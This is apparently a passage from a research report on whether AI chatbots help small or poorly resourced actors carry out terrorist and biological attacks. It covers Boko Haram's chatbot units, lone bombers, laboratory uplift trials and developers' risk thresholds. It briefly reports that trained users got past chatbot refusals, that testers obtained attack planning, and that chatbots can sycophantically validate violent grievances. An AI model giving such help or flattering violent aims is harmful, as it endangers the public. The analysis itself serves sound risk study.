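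Working this way also limited the harm he did. He averaged less than one bomb a year, most of them small enough to post, and a parcel bomb usually injures only the few people near it. He once put a bomb on an airliner, in 1979, and it left twelve passengers with smoke inhalation. More money might have let him work faster, but it would not have given him a laboratory or colleagues, and colleagues might have turned him in sooner. His brother, David Kaczynski, turned him in after newspapers published the bomber's essay on the evils of technology and David recognised the ideas and the style.

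### Short of money, skill or access

An attacker who lacks money can get it through a gift or a robbery. One who lacks skill needs practice or a teacher, and usually a lot of time. One who lacks access needs permission, a job or a theft, and money helps only if it can buy one of these. The three shortages often occur together, but fixing one may not help with the others.

According to the official account, Ivins already had everything he needed, so an extra $1 million in September 2001 would have made almost no difference to him. It would not have helped Aum's biologists either, because they lacked the skill to use it. An outside adviser, human or machine, could have helped Aum more than Ivins, but advice alone would not have got a stranger into the Army's laboratory.

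Access can also replace money, because employees use equipment they have not paid for. The anthrax letters were cheap only for someone who already had such access through work, and few such people want to kill anyone.

Ivins's last months give some idea of how much depended on the laboratory. In November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, the Army withdrew his access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters, and in March 2008 it barred him from all its laboratories, CBS News reported. He still had his expertise. In July 2008 he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him, and agents who then searched his home found a bullet-proof vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. The comparison is imperfect, because by then the FBI was watching him closely and his mental health was much worse. But without the laboratory, his expertise in anthrax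 added little to the threat he posed as an angry man with a gun.

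## Boko Haram and lone attackers who consulted chatbots

Kaczynski taught himself over many years, and Ivins learned at the Army's expense. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an attacker with neither advantage has been able to question a chatbot until the answers make sense. Nigerian insurgents have done this, as have individuals and small cells in North America, Europe and India. It is fairly well established that they asked, but much harder to tell whether the answers made them more dangerous.

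### What former insurgents described

The most detailed evidence comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. ADF Magazine describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists last involved in 2024. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, but she says in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that she still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

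Boko Haram has two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province, which is the Islamic State's local affiliate, and a group usually known by its initials, JAS. Former members of both described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a summary in the American homeland security magazine HSToday. The insurgents started using chatbots in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

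Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State visited the camps of its affiliate and trained selected commanders to use chatbots. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and gave advice afterwards. JAS received similar training through other jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up special AI units. A former JAS commander described one with 23 people, including engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, who worked at a site with solar power, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report that draws on Al Jazeera. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which consulted the systems and sent back advice.

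Fighters mostly asked chatbots how to identify captured equipment, find out why a weapon had failed, improve their explosive devices, plan raids, protect their communications and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. When government troops dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle assaults, the fighters asked a chatbot how to respond. Some former members were open to using weapons that could kill on a mass scale, but they described the group using AI only for conventional warfare.

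One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said it later learned, with the help of AI, that 20 men were sometimes enough. Armies teach their junior officers something similar. The change seems to be that someone in the group sought the advice and the commanders listened to it.

If this account is right, Boko Haram used AI to improve its organisation as much as its technical knowledge. In RAND's terms, the units acquired, interpreted and distributed information, and they put engineers between the chatbot and the fighters. No colleague dared to correct Aum's biologists, and a novice at home has no colleagues to do so. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He may have trusted AI too much, but people do sometimes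 die acquiring tacit knowledge of weapons through practice.

HSToday suggests that the units make the skill more durable than any one member's knowledge. That would matter to an insurgent group. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. A group that loses an engineer can still use its chatbot accounts, but it would need someone who could act on the answers, so the accounts are at best a partial replacement.

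### How far to trust the interviews

The study's main weakness is that it relies on people's memories. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims. Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper that reviewed the 93-page report, adds in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that it contains no company records or forensic evidence tying the group to particular systems. People who have left an armed group may want to please an interviewer, or may find it easier to talk about what a machine did than about what they did. Their accounts also conflict. One man said the group had received answers on everything, while others described refusals.

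The interviews also cannot measure uplift, because nobody knows how the group would have done without AI. Former members said their bombs had become more powerful, but this might be due to chatbots, growing experience, or weapons training, which had long come through the same foreign contacts who taught them about AI. Juelich says the study cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

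Google analysed the findings and concluded that Gemini's answers were not specific enough for real misuse, according to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, a Croatian report based on the New York Times. Meta replied that the study mostly concerned older versions of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic said they design their systems to refuse such requests. All of these companies have an interest in making such claims, but Meta's point is fair, since most of the use in question took place before 2025. Former members said that trained users could often get past a refusal, and Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal testers posing as ordinary users also obtained help from four leading chatbots.

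Boko Haram is also a weak example of a small actor because it is neither small nor short of money. Its insurgency, now in its 17th year, has killed more than 35,000 people and displaced over two million. It can send 200 men on one raid and spare 23 for an AI unit, and for years it has raised money through taxes, robbery and ransoms. Foreign instructors have also come to its camps. A lone attacker can buy the same chatbot subscription for a few dollars a month, but he has no engineers to check the answers and no commander to put them into practice.

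Even so, the study is useful evidence about what the group thought it lacked. Santos and Hani count unusual efforts to get around a shortage of skill as one sign that skill is scarce. Boko Haram assigned staff to chatbots, gave its commanders lessons and rationed access by rank. Its enthusiasm doesn't prove that the chatbots helped, since Aum was also enthusiastic about earthquake machines. But Boko Haram kept this up for a year or two during a war, which makes it likelier that its leaders were benefiting.

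Other evidence about jihadists and AI is less impressive. In June 2025 the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers of its magazine that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the claim as a mistake. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's technical advice amateurish. It included asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest clothing. In supporters' chatrooms they found more talk about possible attacks than signs of anyone carrying one out. Juelich would reply that researchers who look only at what groups put online will miss what happens in the camps. She may be right, but so far her evidence comes from one conflict.

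### Individuals who asked

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings.

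Nobody has published the cost of the attack, but the main visible expenses were renting the truck and buying ordinary retail goods. There is little sign that ChatGPT changed the outcome. Livelsberger had spent most of his adult life in the army, and a federal explosives official said the device was cruder than expected from someone with his experience. He may not have wanted a more sophisticated one, since his notes described the explosion as a wake-up call and not a terrorist attack. A few hours earlier, a man in New Orleans had killed 14 people by driving a rented truck into a crowd. He had scouted the area with smart glasses but is not known to have had help from a chatbot.

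In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, aged 25, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to the FBI, records from an AI chat application showed that he had asked about making powerful explosives. Broekaert and Clarke write that extremists with beliefs like his, who think it would be better if life ended, have "successfully used AI chatbots for operational planning". An attacker could fit that description even if the chatbot made no difference to the attack.

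Prosecutors said Bartkus also had help from Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared his beliefs. They accused Park of sending him large quantities of chemicals and staying with him earlier that year, when the two experimented in a garage. Park died in custody before any trial. The bomb was far more powerful than the one in Las Vegas, and the clinic happened to have no patients that day, so the low number of deaths is weak evidence of how competent Bartkus was. The attack's cost is not public. If the charges were accurate, Park gave him chemicals and someone to practise with, which a chatbot could not.

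In other cases the chatbot had even less to do with technical skill. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at his school in May 2025, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). His victims survived, and the attack needed only a knife. The month before, police in Vienna had arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. They found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. The main effect of his chatbot use was probably to create evidence against him.

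The deadliest case, a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi that killed more than a dozen people in November 2025, involved a cell. The charge sheet, which no court has yet tested, reportedly alleges that the principal accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations, also found that the cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. Indian newspapers reported that members had raised between 2 and 2.6 million rupees (roughly $23,000 to $29,000), which is more than most European cells spent.

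Several of the accused in the Delhi case were doctors, as was one of the men whose bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007. The Delhi bomb went off, but the AI's answers may have had little to do with that. The passage of the charge sheet quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concerns a rocket, whereas the explosion was in a car. The Delhi cell also had links to a jihadist organisation, and nobody outside the investigation knows what its members learned from whom.

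Details of the most recent cases are scarce. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning. British Columbia says it will sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The province's complaint is more about a missed warning than about any skill the attacker gained. She had in effect disclosed something to OpenAI, which flagged her conversations but did not tell the police.

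### A coach, or a faster library

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks chatbots are dangerous because they can hold a conversation. He concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but says that "a bomb-making coach" is very different from a manual. His organisation sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models and judged that 32 per cent produced "genuinely usable" information. The test did not examine whether an untrained person could have used it.

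Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to increasingly take over the work of the Islamic State's remote planners. Messages can expose a secret group, as Shapiro argued, and asking a chatbot may be less risky than writing to a planner in Syria. Attackers could then spend less time on security and routine tasks and more on the attack, which Broekaert and Clarke think could lead to more successful plots. But they say that AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios.

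Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, agrees with part of this. He told DW that lone attackers have "to a certain extent" moved from human planners to AI for support, though he would not say that AI has replaced the humans. He doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more frequent, but he expects many more of them to involve AI in some way.

Dass's view differs somewhat from that of Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the CSIS brief. They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" but no surge in sophisticated attacks. They think AI cannot remove the stress, inexperience, carelessness and bad logistics that often cause untrained people to fail. Graig Klein of Leiden University similarly told Modern Ghana that AI multiplies the force a group already has and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally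 Change Terrorist Threats*, a sceptical article from May 2026, finds limited evidence even of a significant gain in operational capability.

A chatbot resembles a coach in that it answers the specific question asked, at any hour, and can explain the same thing in several ways. Unlike the operative who guided the Sydney brothers in 2017, it cannot mail them components, and it has no stake in the attack or experience of one. But that operative apparently did not check the weight of the luggage, and a good planning assistant might well have prompted the brothers to do so. Small omissions have ruined many plots, and a chatbot that is good at checklists could plausibly help prevent these, even if it teaches no manual skills.

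### More attempts or more successes

Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up several quantities. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula that keeps them apart:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity.

Suppose a country has 40 attempted attacks a year, of which 10 succeed, and each success kills two people on average. If every attacker starts using a chatbot and nothing else changes, the share of attacks involving AI rises to 100 per cent, but there are still 20 deaths a year.

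Now suppose that AI encourages 20 more, less capable people to try, and two of them succeed. There are now 60 attempts, 12 successes and 24 deaths. The success rate has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, but more people have died. The death toll would also be 24 if the original 40 attackers instead became slightly better and 12 of them succeeded. The numbers are invented, but they show that Dass could be right about success rates and Hadley could still be right to worry.

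There is little evidence on attempts. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a notable rise that year in plots where attackers had used AI to learn, picture the attack or refine their plans. But chatbots became much more popular with everyone over the same period, and attackers use the same tools as other people, so a count of plots involving AI would rise for that reason alone, as a count of plots involving smartphones once did. European Union member states reported the same number of jihadist attacks in 2025 as in 2024, although that is one region over one year, and many things other than AI affect the number.

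If AI does increase attempts, encouragement may matter more than instruction. Emily Klein, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. But she thinks it can speed people towards violence by validating their grievances, sometimes almost sycophantically. Remote planners probably did more to encourage recruits than to train them, and a chatbot that agrees with its user could unintentionally have a similar effect. Chatbots could also help steer people away from violence. In April 2026 Throughline, a company that redirects chatbot users in crisis to support services, announced that it would offer help to OpenAI users who showed signs of radicalisation.

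The individual cases show little sign that chatbots made attackers much more successful. The only people who died in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala were two of the attackers, and no attack took place in Vienna. But the sample is small and skewed. Researchers know about these people because investigators seized their phones or computers and chose to mention the chatbot. They are less likely to hear about someone who asked two useful questions and deleted the answers. When police stop a plot early, chat logs may be the only public evidence. These cases therefore don't rule out the modest improvement that Byman and Subrahmanian expect.

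Kempkey and colleagues think that AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempted attacks and their success rate. They consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because physical obstacles remain. They stress that these judgements cover the direction of the effects, not their size, and depend on violent groups getting access to capable systems. Lone individuals often face few physical obstacles to conventional attacks, since knives and vehicles are easy to get and need little skill. AI adds least to these attacks, because a lack of knowledge was not what stopped most people from carrying them out.

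An organised group is more likely than a lone attacker to raise its success rate, because it already has people, materials and reasons to attack repeatedly. A 2 per cent improvement would not show up in one man's single attempt, but it would matter to an insurgency that attacks hundreds of times. That may be why Juelich's former fighters noticed a benefit that is hard to see in individual cases. However, they were describing models from 2023 and 2024, and people who consult chatbots today are using better ones.

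## Laboratory trials: does AI make a novice competent?

Former members of Boko Haram can recall what they asked a chatbot, but their accounts can't show how their war would have gone without one. In a laboratory, researchers can compare how beginners do with and without AI by giving it to some, withholding it from others and counting who succeeds. Biology is a demanding field for such a test because Aum's well-funded programme failed at it.

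### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

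The design suits the question of money and competence unusually well because neither money nor access limited anyone. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with materials supplied and hourly pay. The researchers set goals but gave no written procedures, and they trained participants only in safety and, for four hours, in using AI. Participants worked alone and could not message anyone or post questions online. The AI group used models with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off, so refusals probably do not explain the results.

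Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The uplift ratio, U, is 0.79, which taken literally means AI made people slightly worse, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

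AI looks better on the individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports that the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was two percentage points behind on the other. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent of the group without AI. On the other three tasks where it led, the gap was three to six points. People with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner and got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task.

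Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But a 1.4-fold increase would matter, especially if it multiplied across the many steps of a long project.

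### Four completions against five

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so small chance differences could have changed the main result. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 6.5 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

The trial could have produced its result, five completions in the internet group and four in the AI group, even if AI doubled a beginner's chance of finishing. If the true chance were 3 per cent without AI and 6 per cent with it, groups of this size would average about two completions without AI and between four and five with it. The internet group would then have been somewhat lucky, and the AI group would have done about as expected. A tripling is much less likely, because the 95 per cent interval for the main comparison ends at 2.62.

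The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The trial is better evidence that the tasks were hard, since about 94 per cent of people failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, despite having a free laboratory, free materials and eight weeks. For these beginners, competence was the binding constraint, though time may have been nearly as limiting.

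Almost everyone had expected AI to help more. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent.

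Seventeen virologists are too few to prove much, but their error fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account of tacit knowledge. Someone who has done a procedure for 20 years may no longer notice the parts that a beginner gets wrong.

In a second survey after the result, 65 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it alone and nine had raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. But their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. A trial of the same size would probably miss a rise that small.

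### A different answer on the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Active Site's results, reported large gains for novices. The team gave beginners eight sets of difficult questions and computer exercises related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer tasks, mostly one each, either with AI or without it.

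Novices with AI answered a little over 17 per cent of questions correctly, against about 5 per cent for those with the internet alone, which makes U about 3.5. The odds of a correct answer, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p, were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this ratio overstates the change in how often people were right. The gain is large, and the interval lies well above 1, but novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

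Novices with AI also beat human experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, they scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample. The experts also could not ask colleagues for help, as they would at work.

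The advantage disappeared in one exercise, for which participants received the underlying scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58 per cent, against 53 per cent for those with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper replaced the help AI would otherwise have given, since participants no longer had to find the relevant research, only understand it. That would suggest that AI mainly helped by locating explicit knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to answer.

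Novices gained much more on the computer than at the bench, probably because the kinds of task differ. The age of the models cannot explain the gap, because both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Earlier and smaller trials found less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, summarises two of them. An OpenAI test with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant uplift on written biological tasks, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between plans drawn up with and without AI. A hands-on pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with about ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, was also too small to show a significant effect.

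AI's help on written tasks seems to have grown from hardly measurable in 2024 to substantial with the models of 2025, although the tests differed too much for a firm comparison. No equivalent series of tests exists for physical work. If gains in the laboratory follow gains on written tasks after a delay, Active Site's trial may have taken place early in the rise. But laboratory gains may never follow if the remaining difficulty is manual skill.

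### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation of the gap is tacit knowledge, and several of Hong and colleagues' observations fit it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a good result looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly felt they were missing out.

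Other observations fit less well with the idea that novices lacked only manual skill. AI helped most with growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because it depends on technique usually learned from a mentor. It helped least with a task that required much more analysis on a computer, where one would expect a language model to do well.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, gave a simpler reason in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Zhang and colleagues' novices were poor judges of such answers. Those who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time with AI, and 35 per cent without it. In a laboratory, an overconfident wrong answer may waste a week or more, rather than just losing marks as it would in a test.

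In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that designed the Virology Capabilities Test, went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks to see how much the bad advice had mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the task on which the AI group had fallen behind. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

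Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials that could have worked, whereas the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 per cent of 29 but only 21 per cent of 56, so poor laboratory technique explains fewer of the failures than it had seemed to.

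If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Even so, on this reanalysis part of the failure came from a lack of explicit knowledge, which a better model can supply, rather than tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though nobody has yet tested that with people in a laboratory.

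SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (October 2026) go further in their essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect the public. Active Site's figures give them some support, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected.

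Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably answer that learning one technique is very different from running a programme. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks as separate exercises, and the researchers had simplified some of them. Very few completed even the three core tasks, so the trial supports what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills much better than it supports a claim that beginners could complete a whole project.

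### Old models, and perhaps the wrong people

The most obvious objection to Active Site's result is its age. Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He would like a trial about every six months. Trials are slow less because of money than because few people can run them, since this one took a team of four more than a year.

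He also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do, because they measure the model together with a person who is still learning to use it. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent by themselves on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of the assisted novices. A person who learned to trust the model more might do better, but only if its answers were reliable.

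Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI systems on 20 tasks built from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each system received the evidence available at the time and had to say what the laboratory should do next. The best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Each system had only one attempt per task, and the criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

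A one-sentence hint was often enough to get the right answer, so the systems seem to have had the knowledge but failed to use it without prompting. An experienced biologist could easily supply such hints but a beginner could not, which suggests that people who already have some expertise may gain more from AI than complete beginners.

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Aum's specialists had science degrees, and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a professional, according to the official account. A partly skilled person with one gap to fill might get much more out of a model than a complete beginner. In one of Anthropic's trials in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 64 per cent on written plans with a model and 37 per cent with the internet alone, though nobody judged even the best plan fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested how much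 AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass harm with biology if they thought they could. That is 260 people among 260 million American adults, and 0.3 of a person among the perhaps 300,000 Americans with a doctorate in biological or biomedical sciences. If a novice's chance of success is one in 10,000 and an expert's is one in ten, the groups pose about the same risk, with 0.026 expected successes for novices and 0.03 for experts. Multiplying the novices' chance by ten would then add far more risk than doubling the experts'. These numbers are invented, and with others the experts would matter more, but they illustrate why a trial of only one group would miss an important part of the risk.

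Active Site's participants also differed from typical attackers in other ways. They were probably abler than most people, and they had a well-stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy. But they had only 156 hours, they could not ask another person for help, and their reward for succeeding was a bonus. Some of these differences made success easier and others made it harder, and nobody knows which matters most. In the preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, takes up the wider question of how far the available measurements are from an estimate of actual danger.

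### What the developers say

Developers decide how to release a model before anyone can run a long trial on it, so they rely on quicker tests and their own judgement. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying the models do help, and Active Site's result does not contradict it.

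Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". According to the newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons.

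Anthropic reached a similar verdict on a later version, Mythos 5.1, in September. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It had also judged, again with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

These judgements are not easy to reconcile with the trial. The models are about a year apart, and Rodriguez and colleagues give reasons to think the newer ones advise beginners better. The thresholds also concern how much a model could help someone, while the trial measured how much 77 people gained from it in eight weeks. But nobody outside the company has shown that a person with a basic background can do what CB-1 describes in a laboratory, so the classification is best read as a precaution.

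Anthropic has some interest in making its models sound powerful, but it has also restricted Fable 5 in a way that will annoy legitimate scientists. According to HLTH (2026), an older model now answers many of the biology and chemistry questions that users put to Fable 5. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want access to the most advanced capabilities.

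Some trials now measure uplift by comparing a new model with an existing one, rather than with the internet alone. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices write a plan more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. The report describes the result as not statistically significant. The trial involved no laboratory work, though the company has begun trials that do. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one more release adds danger. But if every developer compares its new model only with the latest open one, each step can look small while the total help available to a beginner keeps growing.

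### Who counts as well-resourced?

Anthropic's phrase doesn't specify an amount of money. "Resources" could mean cash, trained staff, a laboratory, a lawful reason to own one, or government protection. A state has all of these, while a small actor may have one or two. Aum was unusual in having most of them.

The September card says that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If so, a rich group without such experts is like the aeroplane club with £80,000 and no welder. A model that replaced some of the missing expertise would make the group's money useful. On this reading, AI would first remove the public's protection against rich but incompetent groups.

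MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, considers whether the model would let a well-resourced team do without extremely specialised expertise. Because the question is about a team that already has resources, a negative answer does not show how much the same model would help a poorly resourced one.

The threshold for known weapons includes a basic technical background but no budget, though money could still matter there. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory that they did not have to find, equip or explain to anyone. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Much of that must have gone on staff and research, so it is not the price of a private laboratory, but somebody still paid for everything the participants used.

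Money could also make up for a low success rate. If each beginner has a 6 per cent chance of completing a set of tasks, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71.

A lawful employer could train 20 people and keep the best, but a secret group would have to trust all 20, and Shapiro's work on terrorist organisations suggests that could go badly. As with Aum's repeated attempts, the true chance that at least one person succeeds would also be lower if everyone made the same mistake. Still, the example shows how a well-funded group could benefit from a modest uplift that would do little for one person working alone.

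Automation may eventually let money replace some of the hands-on skill too. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and carry out molecular biology experiments that a user requests in ordinary language. The user needs less practical skill, but people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system. For now, someone who wanted to use automation instead of learning the skill would need a very expensive laboratory or permission to use someone else's.

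## Computer intrusions by low-skilled criminals using AI

Breaking into computers takes little more than a laptop, an internet connection and perhaps a rented server. The intruder needs no licence or premises, can reach targets in any country, and usually loses only time when an attempt fails. Competence is therefore nearly the only limit, and a model can supply it directly by running the commands itself. In a laboratory, a beginner needs equipment that somebody has paid for and has to carry out by hand what the model describes.

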